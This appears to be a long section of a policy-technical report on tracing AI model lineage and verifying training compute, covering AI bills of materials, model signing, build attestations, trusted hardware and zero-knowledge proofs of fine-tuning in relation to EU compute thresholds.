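| How much compute did the whole chain take? | Energy only | Energy, after adding A's | Energy, after adding A's and B's |
| What data did this step add? | Answered | Answered | Answered (none) |
| Did the chain's data include copyrighted works? | Answered | Only through A's record | Only through B's and A's records |
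| Is a particular book in the data? | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered |

The records cover ancestry and each company's additions well. Read alone, D's record is badly misleading about the model because it lists no training data, which is accurate only for D's step. CycloneDX allows ancestors to form a hierarchy, so D could copy A's entry into its own file, but it could copy only what A or B had published.

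Filling in every element still wouldn't help the novelist from the earlier example. The G7's dataset hash covers the whole dataset file, so it could later prove which collection A had declared, but not that the collection contains a particular book. Proving that would take the hash tree described earlier, which none of the elements requires.

The energy figure in A's record might let B avoid the EU's much stricter substitute threshold. From A's 2 million kWh and the type of chip, B could estimate that the original model took between 3 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. B's own 5 × 10²³ FLOP is then at most 17% of the original, about half the permitted share. The Commission has not said whether it would accept an estimate made from energy, but B would have a much stronger argument than if it had no estimate. A published FLOP figure would remove the need for one.

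### What publishers fill in

Few people on the hubs deal with either format directly. On Hugging Face, a model's documentation is mainly its model card, a text file that CycloneDX's guide describes as mostly unstructured. The publisher can add structured tags that identify the parent model ("base_model") and one of four relations to it. In the example, B's tags would list A's repository and the relation "fine-tune", and D's would list B's repository and the relation "quantised version".

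These simple tags record in machine-readable form how the child model was derived from its parent, which is an advantage over CycloneDX and SPDX, where this is mostly left to free text. An official could use the tags to exclude quantised copies and examine only the models whose publishers did some training. However, a tag identifies a repository, not a particular revision, and it is useful only if the publisher fills it in.

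AI SBOM generators build on the same material. Bennet's presentation includes one that collects information about a model from sources such as Hugging Face, GitHub and user guides, then produces SPDX records for the model and its datasets. It flags conflicts between the sources, for example over licences, which a publisher writing a model card by hand would easily miss. Rajbahadur and colleagues report a case study at a multinational company, where the SPDX fields made it possible to partly automate records for third-party AI models.

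These tools work best on facts that are already in the files. CycloneDX's sample for Qwen-7B takes the architecture name from a configuration file in the repository. The learning method required a judgement, and the sample lists it as "supervised", although the guide's own definition of "self-supervised" better describes how a language model learns from raw text. A generator likewise has to guess or leave a gap when a parent model or training run is undocumented.

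An AI bill of materials will probably often have gaps, given the poor documentation of training data and dataset licences described earlier. Most providers also don't disclose the energy costs of training, according to CycloneDX's guide, which connects this to the AI Act's exemption for models under free and open-source licences. Because other people can download and modify these models, fine-tuners often most need compute figures for the parent models whose developers have the least reason to publish them.

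## Signatures and build attestations across generations

An AI bill of materials is an ordinary file, so anyone who can edit it can change the parent's name, and anyone can copy it next to a different set of weights. The third condition is meant to prevent this by requiring each record to point by hash to exact files and to the parent's record. Publishers now have a standard way to tie a signature to a model's files, but no agreed way to tie a child's record to its parent's. People working on the standards have argued for opposite designs.

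### How a publisher signs a model

The common format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented it that June. Google (2025) had announced version 1.0 of the signing software in April. Signing and checking a model takes six steps:

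1. The signing program hashes every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest with a fixed layout, so the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It signs the whole manifest with the publisher's key.
4. It saves the signature in a separate file. The model's own files don't change, so the method works with any file format.
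5. If the publisher uses the Sigstore signing service, the program also enters the signature in a public log.
6. Whoever downloads the model hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

Signing each file separately would be simpler, but CoSAI warns that the files could get out of sync and that customers would have to fetch and check many signatures. The manifest keeps one hash per file, so a user who needs only one of several formats in a repository can check only that format. The program can also reduce the manifest to a single root hash that represents the whole model in other documents.

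A thief who copies a company's long-lived signing key can sign malicious models in its name until somebody notices. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid long-lived keys. The training job proves its identity to a certificate authority, much as a user signs in to a website with an existing account, and gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and a proof of that entry is distributed with the model, so anyone can check the signature long after the certificate expires. A company that watches the log can spot a model that a rogue insider signed in its name. Google recommends Sigstore partly because the log prevents a publisher or hub from showing different users different models. A regulator would want the same assurance, since it needs to inspect the weights that the public gets.

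Anyone checking a model's signature has to know whose signature to expect. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* uses Meta's Llama 3.1 as its example of a signed model, and customers check models from NVIDIA's catalogue, NGC, against NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published this copy and that nobody has changed it since, but not who trained the model.

A signature made at publication covers whatever files exist by then, including any that an insider changed after training. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and considers a second signature at publication worthwhile.

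### Signed statements about how a model was made

An OMS signature covers a model's files but not its history. The history is usually recorded in an in-toto statement, named after an open framework for signed claims about software. Each statement contains a subject with the hash of the thing it describes, a label for the type of claim, and the claim itself. The signer wraps the statement in a signed envelope. OMS signatures use the same layout, with the list of file hashes as the content.

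Every statement carries its subject's hash, so people who have never met can sign separate statements about one model, and a reader can find them all by searching for that hash. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, OMS contributor ralphbean assumes that the subject will always be the model's root hash. That would give model records the shared identifier that ordinary SBOMs often lack. But the root hash depends on which files the publisher includes, and a hub that signs uploads would also have to decide which files to include.

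The best-known standard for statements about how software was built is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its documentation compares an SBOM to the ingredient label on food, and SLSA to the safety rules that make the label credible. SLSA treats producing a file as a build, and fine-tuning fits that description well because it takes base weights and a dataset and produces new weights. SLSA's *Security levels* sets out the build levels, which the current version, 1.2, keeps.

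| Level | Requirement | What it protects against | In a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | Nothing | No record |
| Build L1 | A record of how the producer built the package | Mistakes and poor documentation | The developer may write the record itself |
| Build L2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build | The platform that ran the job signs the record |
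| Build L3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build | The developer cannot forge the platform's record |

The move from L1 to L2 matters most for lineage. At L1, a developer can leave a parent model out of the record. At L2, the platform generates the record, and in the SLSA format dependencies include everything the build fetches, which for a fine-tuning job would include the parent's weights. The record must also include the settings the user passed to the job. If those give the number of training steps and the tokens in each, an official could multiply them to get D and estimate the compute with the 6 × P × D formula, even though the format has no field for compute. The format treats these settings as untrusted, so someone still has to check them.

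These levels protect less than they seem to if the developer owns the build platform, because one part of the company is then vouching for another. SLSA can reduce the risk from insiders at an organisation that customers already trust, but it doesn't address producers who intend to deceive.

SLSA version 1.2 added levels for source code, and two more sets of levels are still drafts. According to SLSA's *Tracks*, the build-environment track would require the platform to check its own machines against known good values before a job starts, with hardware support at the highest level. The dependency track covers components that a company brings in from outside, and it bears directly on a dispute about parent and child models.

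### Where to record the parent

C2PA's guidance lists the parent model and the fine-tuning data as ingredients in the child's signed record, and its examples give each ingredient a download address and a hash. For companies that release many versions of a model, C2PA suggests treating every intermediate checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, as a separate asset whose ingredients are the previous checkpoint and the training data. A reader could then trace two releases back to the checkpoint where they diverged. That would prevent the double counting described earlier, because readers could see that a merged model's parents share an ancestor and count its compute once.

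CoSAI's "signature chaining" works the same way. A company that builds a model from someone else's first verifies the existing statements, then signs its own, which can include the information from the earlier ones, so each generation adds one link to the chain of signatures.

Other contributors to the model-signing project want the child's signature and build attestation to be completely independent of the parent's. They say the child consists of new files, and its signature only has to show that nobody has altered them. They consider it enough for the fine-tuner to check the parent's signature before starting. They think ancestry belongs in the AI SBOM, where SPDX and CycloneDX already have places for it. They add that SLSA is not transitive, meaning that a high level for a child model implies nothing about its parent, so linking the two build attestations would suggest an assurance that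 doesn't exist.

Keeping statements separate also has a practical advantage. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by ralphbean, raises the concern that statements about a model accumulate over its life. An outside laboratory might add an audit a year after release. If the original signature covered the file that holds all the statements, every addition would break it, and a company that wanted to drop one statement would also have to discard the publisher's signature. The drawback of separate statements is that somebody can remove one without invalidating anything. To guard against this, ralphbean suggests that customers require particular statements from particular signers. That works for a bank with a security team, but a regulator could do the same only if the law specified which statements a model must have.

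SLSA levels are still not transitive in version 1.2. Users can check each dependency in turn, but no level covers a product together with everything inside it. The current draft of SLSA's *Dependency Track* explains that this is because most open-source projects publish no build attestations, which makes it impossible to check every dependency for most software. The draft instead has each company sign a record for every outside component it takes in, giving the component's hash and the checks the company ran. At the highest level, the record must also give the result of looking for the supplier's own attestations: verified, failed, not attempted or unavailable. The company's build attestation should then point to these records by hash.

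This makes part of the case for independence outdated. If company B fine-tuned company A's model under the draft, B's build attestation would lead to B's intake record for A's model, and that record would lead to A's attestations where they exist. B would vouch only for its own checks, which answers the objection about false assurance. The draft doesn't mention AI models and might need adjustment for them. Its definition of a dependency is already stricter than the AI SBOM formats because it excludes components without a hash, so a bare name such as SpeakLeash's "Mistral 7B v0.2" would not qualify.

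Both camps want a signed document that identifies the parent model. Enforcement depends on whether that document points to the parent's files or to the parent's record. Suppose developer B builds on developer A's model. With a hash of A's files, a reader can find every statement about them, including any that A signs later. A hash of A's record fixes what A had claimed when B started work. If A's first record mentions a private collection of books and A, facing a lawsuit, replaces it with a vaguer one, the file hash leads a reader to the new record. The record hash does not match the new record, which reveals the change, and anyone who kept a copy of the old record can prove that it is the one B relied on.

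A rule should require both hashes, which total 64 bytes. The independent design provides the file hash if SBOM authors fill it in. It would fully meet the third condition if the SBOM's entry for the parent also included the hash of the parent's record and the author signed the SBOM.

### Checking a chain of three models

In the chain from the previous section, A trained a base model, B fine-tuned it on medical questions, and D quantised B's model for use in hospitals. If all three signed their files and records, and each record holds both hashes of its parent, a hospital that downloads D's model can check each step back to A's. If every check succeeds, the hospital knows which exact files each company started from and what each company declared about its own step.

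If someone alters a weight file in D's model on a mirror site, the check fails and the hospital learns which file differs. It doesn't learn who changed the file or why, and a harmless repair would fail the check just as a backdoor would.

Tampering earlier in the chain is harder to detect. If B fine-tuned a corrupted copy of A's model, the check on D's files still succeeds, because D signed exactly what it made. The hospital can detect the problem only by comparing the parent hash in B's record with the hashes that A signed. B could have caught it by checking A's signature before fine-tuning, as OpenSSF advises whenever one model serves as input for another. If B had recorded its parent only by name, nobody further down the chain could have noticed the substitution.

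If B published no signed record, D can still hash the files it received from B and sign a statement that it quantised those exact files. The hospital can then trace the model back to B but no further. B's page may name A as the parent, but that claim is unsigned. The hospital also can't add up the chain's compute, because it has a figure only for D's tiny step. CoSAI expects such gaps and advises companies to build fallbacks that preserve partial checks. The draft SLSA result "unavailable" would at least show that D had looked for B's attestation and found none.

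Pointing to the files has an advantage here, because D could not have included the hash of a record that did not yet exist. If B signs a record six months later, its subject hash will match the one D wrote down, which completes the chain without any change to D's record.

Signatures offer the least protection against false statements. Suppose B used 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of A's 3 × 10²⁴ and well over the EU's one-third threshold, but signs a record that states 5 × 10²³. Every hash matches and every signature is valid. The hospital can prove that B made the statement, and the public log shows when, but the hospital has no evidence of how much compute B really used.

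### What a signature proves

CoSAI bases its advice on this limitation. In its "claimant model", customers decide which signers to believe. A signature shows who made a claim and that nobody has edited it, but not whether the claim is true. How easily an outsider can check whether a claim is true depends on which of CoSAI's three kinds it is.

| Kind of claim | Example from company B | How an outsider could check it |
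|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The model consists of these files with these hashes | Hash the files again |
| Provenance | B made the model from A's weights and one medical dataset | Needs evidence from the training run, or a comparison with A's weights |
| Property | The model scores 80% on a medical exam | Run the exam on the published weights |

Rules about compute and training data depend almost entirely on provenance claims, which are the hardest to check. A signature lets users verify a model's integrity, but on its own it still leaves them trusting the trainer about provenance, although they can now hold the trainer to a fixed statement. The README for *model-signing* 1.1.1 blurs this difference. It says the software provides verifiable claims about both integrity and provenance, so that users needn't simply trust whoever trained the model.

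A valid signature can make malicious code harder to detect. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders planted a backdoor in widely used network software, and the malicious libraries carried a valid certificate. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OMS format, says this partly explains why the libraries went undetected for months.

The claimant model works best for producers with a reputation to lose. One false record would seriously damage NVIDIA's reputation, but the owner of a new anonymous account can simply open another. Sigstore ties a signature to an account or an automated job, so a regulator would still have to find the company behind it. Still, if an official later learned from cloud invoices that B had misreported its compute, the signed, dated record would be far better evidence than an edited web page.

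Getting the same claim from more than one party also helps. If B's cloud platform signs the build attestation and B signs the model, B can't lie about the parent without the platform's help. Even so, Red Hat Research Quarterly lists confirming that a model is a fine-tune of its declared parent, with no further hidden training, among the unsolved problems of AI bills of materials.

### Systems that write and check the links

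Publishers won't compute parent hashes by hand, so the training pipeline has to do it. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype, built by Intel researchers, in which a program runs beside the pipeline and hashes every input and output. Before the pipeline uses an input, the program has a verification service check that input's attestation. When the job ends, the program signs an attestation for the output that includes the hash of each input's attestation. A later user can follow these hashes back through as many generations as their policy requires. The job runs in a trusted execution environment so that the company operating the machines can't interfere unnoticed.

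Atlas writes its records as C2PA manifests and stores them in an extended version of Sigstore's log, so it combines several of the standards already described. The team tested fine-tuning on BERT, an older language model, and on a model that ranks search results. Training slowed by less than 8%, mainly because of generating manifests. That percentage might well be smaller on a large run, where hashing files is a small part of the total work, but the team ran only preliminary tests on small models. The prototype's trusted environment covered CPUs, while support for GPUs was still emerging, and the team left training across many machines to future work.

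Spoczynski and colleagues consider that a producer may misstate what went into a model, and they argue that tracking every input makes omissions detectable. That holds for training inside an Atlas pipeline. If a developer trains elsewhere and signs the result by ordinary means, there is no such record to check the developer's claims against.

Sharif's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force extends the chain from the finished model to its answers. When a company puts a model online, it signs a record that ties a new key to the hash of the weights, and the server signs each answer with that key. A customer can then trace an answer back to the deployment, the weights and the training corpus. This would be useful for the many derivative models that customers can reach only through a paid service, because those customers have no files to hash. A dishonest operator could still sign answers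 that came from a different model, although the record has a field for evidence from the hardware.

The proposal's record also lists the rounding error in each layer of a quantised model. Readers can reject a file with unusually large errors, which may be a sign of tampering during the conversion. The design assumes a single line of descent under one company's control. Each record refers back to one predecessor, which doesn't suit a merged model.

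Large companies can use signed records before every model in the chain has them. ralphbean imagines a security team that downloads a model, verifies whatever attestations come with it and signs a summary of the results. A quality team then adds its own signed test results, and production servers load only models with the required signatures. CoSAI's version of such a policy can also reject unsafe file formats. Requiring signatures gives suppliers a commercial reason to sign, just as buyers' requirements gave some software suppliers a reason to provide SBOMs.

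A company can also cut the chain of attestations short when it copies a model into its own registry. In ralphbean's account, the security team may keep all, some or none of the original attestations at that point, and employees then see a summary that the model passed. If they fine-tune the model and release the result, the summary may be the only parent record they can link to, and an official who wants A's compute figure would have to ask the company for the originals. A lineage rule would therefore need to require companies to keep the parent's own records.

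### Who signs models so far

NVIDIA began signing its NGC models in March 2025 and describes itself as the first major hub to do so. It signs models just before publication, so the signatures identify the publisher and let users check that the files haven't changed, but they don't cover earlier training. The OMS format has a section for extra information such as training data sources and hardware, but Maruseac and colleagues listed support for it as future work.

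OpenSSF's *Case Study* (July 2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's hub for datasets and models, automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. Publishers would have no extra work, in line with the main lesson from SBOMs. The case study also names Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the format, but the features it describes for Kaggle belong to the prototype.

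Hugging Face matters most because it hosts most of the chains. In late 2025 ralphbean noted that Hugging Face had no feature for signing the models it receives, and that the OMS project planned to approach it about adding one. Meanwhile, publishers can attach their own signatures. The AI company Cohere does this for its models there, according to a summary of a company post by Maloney and Parikh.

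C2PA's approach is less mature. Spoczynski and colleagues found so little support for automatically generating model manifests that they wrote their own library of about 2,300 lines of code.

Ordinary software registries have older and better-integrated signing tools than model registries, yet the SLSA draft still starts from the premise that most upstream open-source projects publish no build attestations. Model chains have the advantage of being short and leading back to few sources. All 46 Nemotron models that Chang and colleagues traced began from weights made by Alibaba, Meta or NVIDIA. If those three companies signed their base models, and each child's record gave its parent's hash, all 46 would have a signed starting point.

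## Compute attestation and proofs of training

If Alibaba, Meta and NVIDIA signed their base models, every child model's record could point to a signed starting file, but the signatures wouldn't show whether the compute figures in the records were right. In the earlier example, company B used 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, signed a record stating 5 × 10²³ and passed every check. Meeting the fourth condition takes evidence that doesn't depend on B's own statements. The cheapest kind, a cloud company's billing records, gives a rough upper limit on B's compute. The strongest kind can prove every step of a fine-tune, but so far only for small jobs, and it can cost about a thousand times as much as the training.

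### Counting operations

The European Commission describes two ways of estimating training compute. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips (N), the seconds they ran (L), their peak speed in FLOP per second (H) and the average share of that speed they reached (U). The architecture method uses the earlier 6 × P × D formula, based on the number of weights (P) and training tokens (D).

Suppose B is honest this time and fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 1.2 trillion tokens. It rents 1,024 H100 chips for 11.5 days, or 993,600 seconds.

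| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 × 993,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 50% | 5.03 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Architecture | 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.2 × 10¹² | 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP |

The results agree because the example assumes, as the Commission does, that the chips ran at half their peak speed. If they had run at only 30% of peak, the hardware method would give 3 × 10²³, and an estimate based on the usual 50% would be off by more than the 30% error the Commission allows.

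One of the Commission's examples suggests that such gaps occur. Its "Model H" has about a billion weights and took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, which comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the hardware method. The architecture method gives the same figure only if the model was trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model on the list. The Commission gives no token count for Model H, but it seems more likely that the chips ran far below half speed.

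Each method also needs adjusting. Chip time includes work that the Commission leaves out of the total, such as evaluating the model, training a separate reward model, or recalculating values to save memory. The formula is for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. If a model has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token, putting the full trillion into the formula overstates the compute about thirtyfold.

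To check B's figure, an outsider therefore needs either the chip-hours from somebody who saw the hardware or the token count from somebody who saw the run. Anyone with the files can count the weights, however.

### Billing records

A developer can put much of this information into a signed record. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed training claims that cover the type of chip, the start and end times and a checksum of the training logs, all tied to the finished model's hash. The claims don't include the number of chips, which the hardware method needs, and every item is still the developer's own statement.

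A cloud company's billing records show how many chips of which type B rented, and for how long. Even at peak speed, 1,024 H100s could perform only about 10²⁴ operations in 11.5 days, almost exactly a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train company A's base model. No real training job sustains peak speed, so the invoice alone shows that B stayed under the EU's one-third threshold. The dishonest B would have needed about 840,000 chip-hours at half speed, three times as many as the invoice shows.

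This ceiling depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations equally at any precision. Unless an official knew that B trained in 16-bit, they would have to double the ceiling.

Billing records cost almost nothing, since they already exist, but an official needs legal power to demand them and has to trust the cloud company's accounts. They don't show whether the chips were used to train a model, used to answer customers' questions or left idle, and they don't identify the model that came out. They are also of little use when a company owns its data centre, as A might, because no outside seller has kept a record.

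### Chips that sign what they ran

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can tie the hardware to a particular piece of work. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe it as a part of a processor that isolates a program so that others cannot tamper with it or see its secrets. An attestation from a TEE typically works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
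2. When a program starts, the hardware hashes its code.
3. The chip signs that hash together with whatever the program reports.
4. A reader checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the code's hash with that of a program that someone has inspected.

If the program counted its training tokens and hashed its starting weights, data and final weights, the attestation would link a compute figure to the parent and child models. Anyone who trusted the manufacturer could check it in moments.

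Such an attestation would not prove every claim about the data. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report, where trusted computing can show that the report came from a certain website but not that it is raining. Similarly, a TEE could show which file B trained on, but not that B had a licence for it. Akgül and colleagues go further, arguing that TEEs alone cannot establish which data a developer used. That is true of an attestation that covers only the code, but a program that hashed each batch as it read it would show which data was used to anyone who trusted the hardware.

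Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, class trusted execution environments (TEEs) as fast, but users must trust the chip vendor and its implementation. People already rely on TEEs when money is at stake. Allen and colleagues report that builders of nearly half the blocks on the Ethereum blockchain use them. Large training runs are harder to attest because hundreds or thousands of chips constantly exchange data. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that NVIDIA's TEEs for graphics processors (GPUs) have neither the interface nor the speed to hash that traffic continuously inside a server. SLSA's draft build-environment track would at least standardise how a platform checks its machines before a job starts.

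### Re-running part of the work

An auditor can check a training run without relying on special hardware by repeating part of it. In proof-of-learning, an early scheme of this kind, the trainer saves copies of the weights at intervals, along with the data used between them. The auditor picks a few intervals, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the next copy. Akgül and colleagues describe later work on how a trainer might game such audits, for example by logging only part of the run or choosing convenient checkpoints.

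Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* adapted the approach to international rules. Its important addition was a log written by the chips instead of the developer, in which each chip would occasionally record a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later read the logs from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training transcript that explained each logged hash. Inspectors would then re-run parts of the transcript.

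Re-running is difficult in practice because the same training step can give slightly different results each time. Computers round after each addition, so the order matters. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the additions go from left to right, and 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that varies, so a hash of the result would rarely match. Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, and found it was 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% with sequences of 8,192.

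Hardware faults can also look like cheating. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite roughly one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of ten million GPU-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors. An auditor therefore can't reject a whole run over one mismatch, and a careful cheater could try to pass off tampering as hardware faults.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) greatly reduces the resources needed for re-running by storing fingerprints of the weights instead of full copies. At every step, the system records a hash of the data, fingerprints of the weights before and after, and a hash of the optimiser's state (the running averages that guide each update). Each entry is linked to the one before it. The system replays a random share of the steps during training, and a verifier can then check the finished record with little computation.

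To make a fingerprint, the system multiplies each table of weights by a fixed table Q with fewer columns, then hashes the result. If Q has 100 columns, anyone who edits a row of weights without changing the fingerprint must alter more than 100 numbers in that row. This prevents a cheater from hiding a small, targeted edit between two steps.

Liu and Sharma tested models of between 100 million and 2 billion weights, including some spread over several machines. In one reference run with 2.02 billion weights and sequences of 2,048 tokens, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

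The random replays are better suited to enforcing compute rules than to checking whether a model was trained on a particular book. If the system replays 1% of steps and a trainer falsified 500, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But one novel can fit into a single step of a large run, and the system would miss a single false step 99% of the time. Checking for individual works would therefore require many more replays.

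The weakest part of the design is its protection against the trainer, who controls the machine. Liu and Sharma's security proof assumes that a cryptographic system guards the recording software. Their fast implementation instead hides the keys in obfuscated code and assumes that the trainer can't reverse-engineer it. That may be enough for their purpose of making research papers easier to trust, but a company facing a large fine would have the money and motive to try.

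### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights. The trainer first commits to its inputs, so that it can't change them later, and writes the calculation as a long list of equations. Random challenges then test whether all the equations hold.

Checking a matrix multiplication can take far less computation than repeating it, and matrix multiplication accounts for most of the work in a language model. Suppose a trainer claims that C = A × B, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Recomputing C takes about 69 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers r and test whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Real proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea, and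 most of the computation falls on the trainer, who has to prepare the proof.

The test works only with exact arithmetic. When a GPU rounds, A(Br) and Cr can differ even if C is correct, because the additions happen in a different order. Most systems therefore convert the model's numbers to whole numbers and prove that version of the calculation, which differs slightly from the one GPUs normally perform.

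Akgül and colleagues apply proofs of training to LoRA adapters. The trainer builds a hash tree over its examples, with each entry covering the example's source, licence and preprocessing. For every step, the trainer proves that the batch came from this tree and that the update followed the declared method. The system combines these step proofs into a single proof linking the hash of the starting weights to the hash of the result. The trainer therefore could not declare a clean dataset and train on another, but the proof would not detect a false licence entry.

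VeriLoRA, which Xia and colleagues tested, proves adapter steps in a similar way. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it, without proving the training itself. Because the auditor chooses the text after the commitment, the developer can't tune the model to it.

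| System | What the proof covers | Largest model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akgül and colleagues | Adapter training on a committed dataset | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step; under 0.2 seconds to check |
| VeriLoRA | Adapter training steps | 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds per step, about 1,000 times the step itself |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on the auditor's text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations; under 0.5 seconds to check |

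Xia and colleagues point out that the first row omits the model size, so it is impossible to tell whether the faster times come from a better method or a smaller model. In their own tests, one VeriLoRA step on a 13-billion-weight model with 2,048 tokens needed 45 gigabytes of memory, too much for a 40-gigabyte chip, and took 327 seconds on a chip with more memory. Proofs can also make the model slightly worse. Akgül and colleagues' approximations raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2–3%.

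For a small fine-tune, the proving time is tolerable. Ten thousand steps would take two to four days to prove at the speeds Akgül and colleagues report, or two to four weeks with VeriLoRA on one chip. If each step covers one sequence of 2,048 tokens, Company B's 1.2 trillion tokens would take more than 300 years on the faster system, before allowing for the size of B's model. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore suit data rules much better than compute thresholds, since a fine-tune small enough to prove is far below any compute threshold.

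The score proof lets a developer show how well a model predicts a text without revealing the model's weights. This could give a copyright holder some evidence, because a model that predicts a novel unusually well may have memorised it. The evidence would be weak, though, because tests on a finished model have the limits described earlier.

### Bounding how far a child departs from its parent

*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) addresses the narrower question of how much a child model differs from its parent. The developer proves that the difference Δ = W* − W₀ between the child's weights W* and the parent's weights W₀ stays within a declared limit. The limit can apply to the overall size of Δ, to its rank (a LoRA adapter with inner dimension 16 has rank at most 16), or to the number of weights changed. In the paper's example, a cloud service promises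 a client an update of rank 4 but makes one of rank 20 to plant a backdoor, and the proof fails.

The proof needs no trusted hardware, and it can stay small because of the limit. Shang and Chen prove that a short proof is impossible in general if the changes follow no pattern. Their size test adds up the entries of Δ with random plus and minus signs, which measures the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). But they define the limit with the spectral norm, which can be many times smaller, so an honest developer who met the stated limit could fail the test. A policy would have to define the limit with the Frobenius norm.

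These proofs can also be chained, because their limits add up. If B's update to A's model has rank at most 16 and C's update to B's has rank at most 16, then C's model differs from A's by rank at most 32. Limits on the size of the change and the number of changed weights add up in the same way. An official could therefore confirm that C's model is close to A's without seeing either company's data.

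Closeness to the base model is weak evidence that training used little compute, since a long training run can end near where it started. It is also weak evidence of safety. Shang and Chen argue that backdoors usually need larger or more complex changes than ordinary fine-tuning, but they acknowledge that small changes can have disproportionate effects and recommend behavioural tests as well.

### A blueprint for the largest runs

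None of these proofs covers the pre-training of a large base model, where most of a chain's compute is used. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image model much smaller than today's language models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the difficulty comes from trying to prove everything, and propose proving only a random sample of the actual floating-point calculation.

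The trainer would first publish hashes of its training specification, dataset and initial weights. During the run it would publish hashes of six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step, while an independent device hashed the traffic between servers. An auditor would later choose steps and entries at random. The trainer would repeat the calculations for those entries and prove in zero knowledge that the results matched the published hashes. If 1% of the entries in a table were wrong, the chance that 4,605 random picks would all miss them would be about 10⁻²⁰.

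Compute rules need fewer checks. Each proof would include a running total of FLOP and fail if the total went over a declared maximum. Seven random checks of the inputs would have a 99% chance of catching a trainer who secretly used twice the declared data, and the network device could count any extra steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000–25,000.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
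|---|---|---|
| Forcing a fixed order of operations | 1.6–8.2% slower | Measured: 7 billion weights, eight chips |
| Hashing the intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% slower | Projected from a trial program that cost 1.6–3.3% |
| Total cost to the trainer at 405 billion weights | 2–10% | Projected |
| Proving one full step at that size | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Projected |
| Broad set of audit checks on a $100 million run | $326,000 | Projected |
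| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Projected |

The only complete measurement comes from a model less than a fiftieth the size of the one in the projection, and the projected total assumes that better software will cut the hashing overhead by more than half. Some common ways of splitting a model across chips would add further delay until someone writes a new communication program.

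Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward half of a training step, in the arithmetic that GPUs actually use. Nobody has done this for a full language model. Their target is a model with only one million weights, and they say that failure at that scale would force a redesign. Other problems include matching network traffic to the trainer's data and building a tamper-evident network device whose design anyone can inspect. The plan also leaves out reinforcement learning, training runs spread across several data centres, and models that use only some of their weights for each token, although many leading models depend on at least one of these.

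The blueprint would therefore be most useful for a base model like A's. It would be less useful for a fine-tune on a single server with eight chips, because the chips exchange data inside the machine, where the network device couldn't record it.

### Runs that nobody declared

Proving that one training run happened does not rule out contributions from other runs, a gap known as the completeness problem. B could give a valid proof of a 5 × 10²³ FLOP fine-tune without disclosing a larger one that produced its starting weights. Requiring the proof to begin at the hash of A's published files and end at the hash of the files B releases would prevent this. It would not account for compute used to create the training data. If B used 10²⁴ FLOP to generate private synthetic examples, the EU's cumulative count would include that compute, but a proof of the fine-tune would not.

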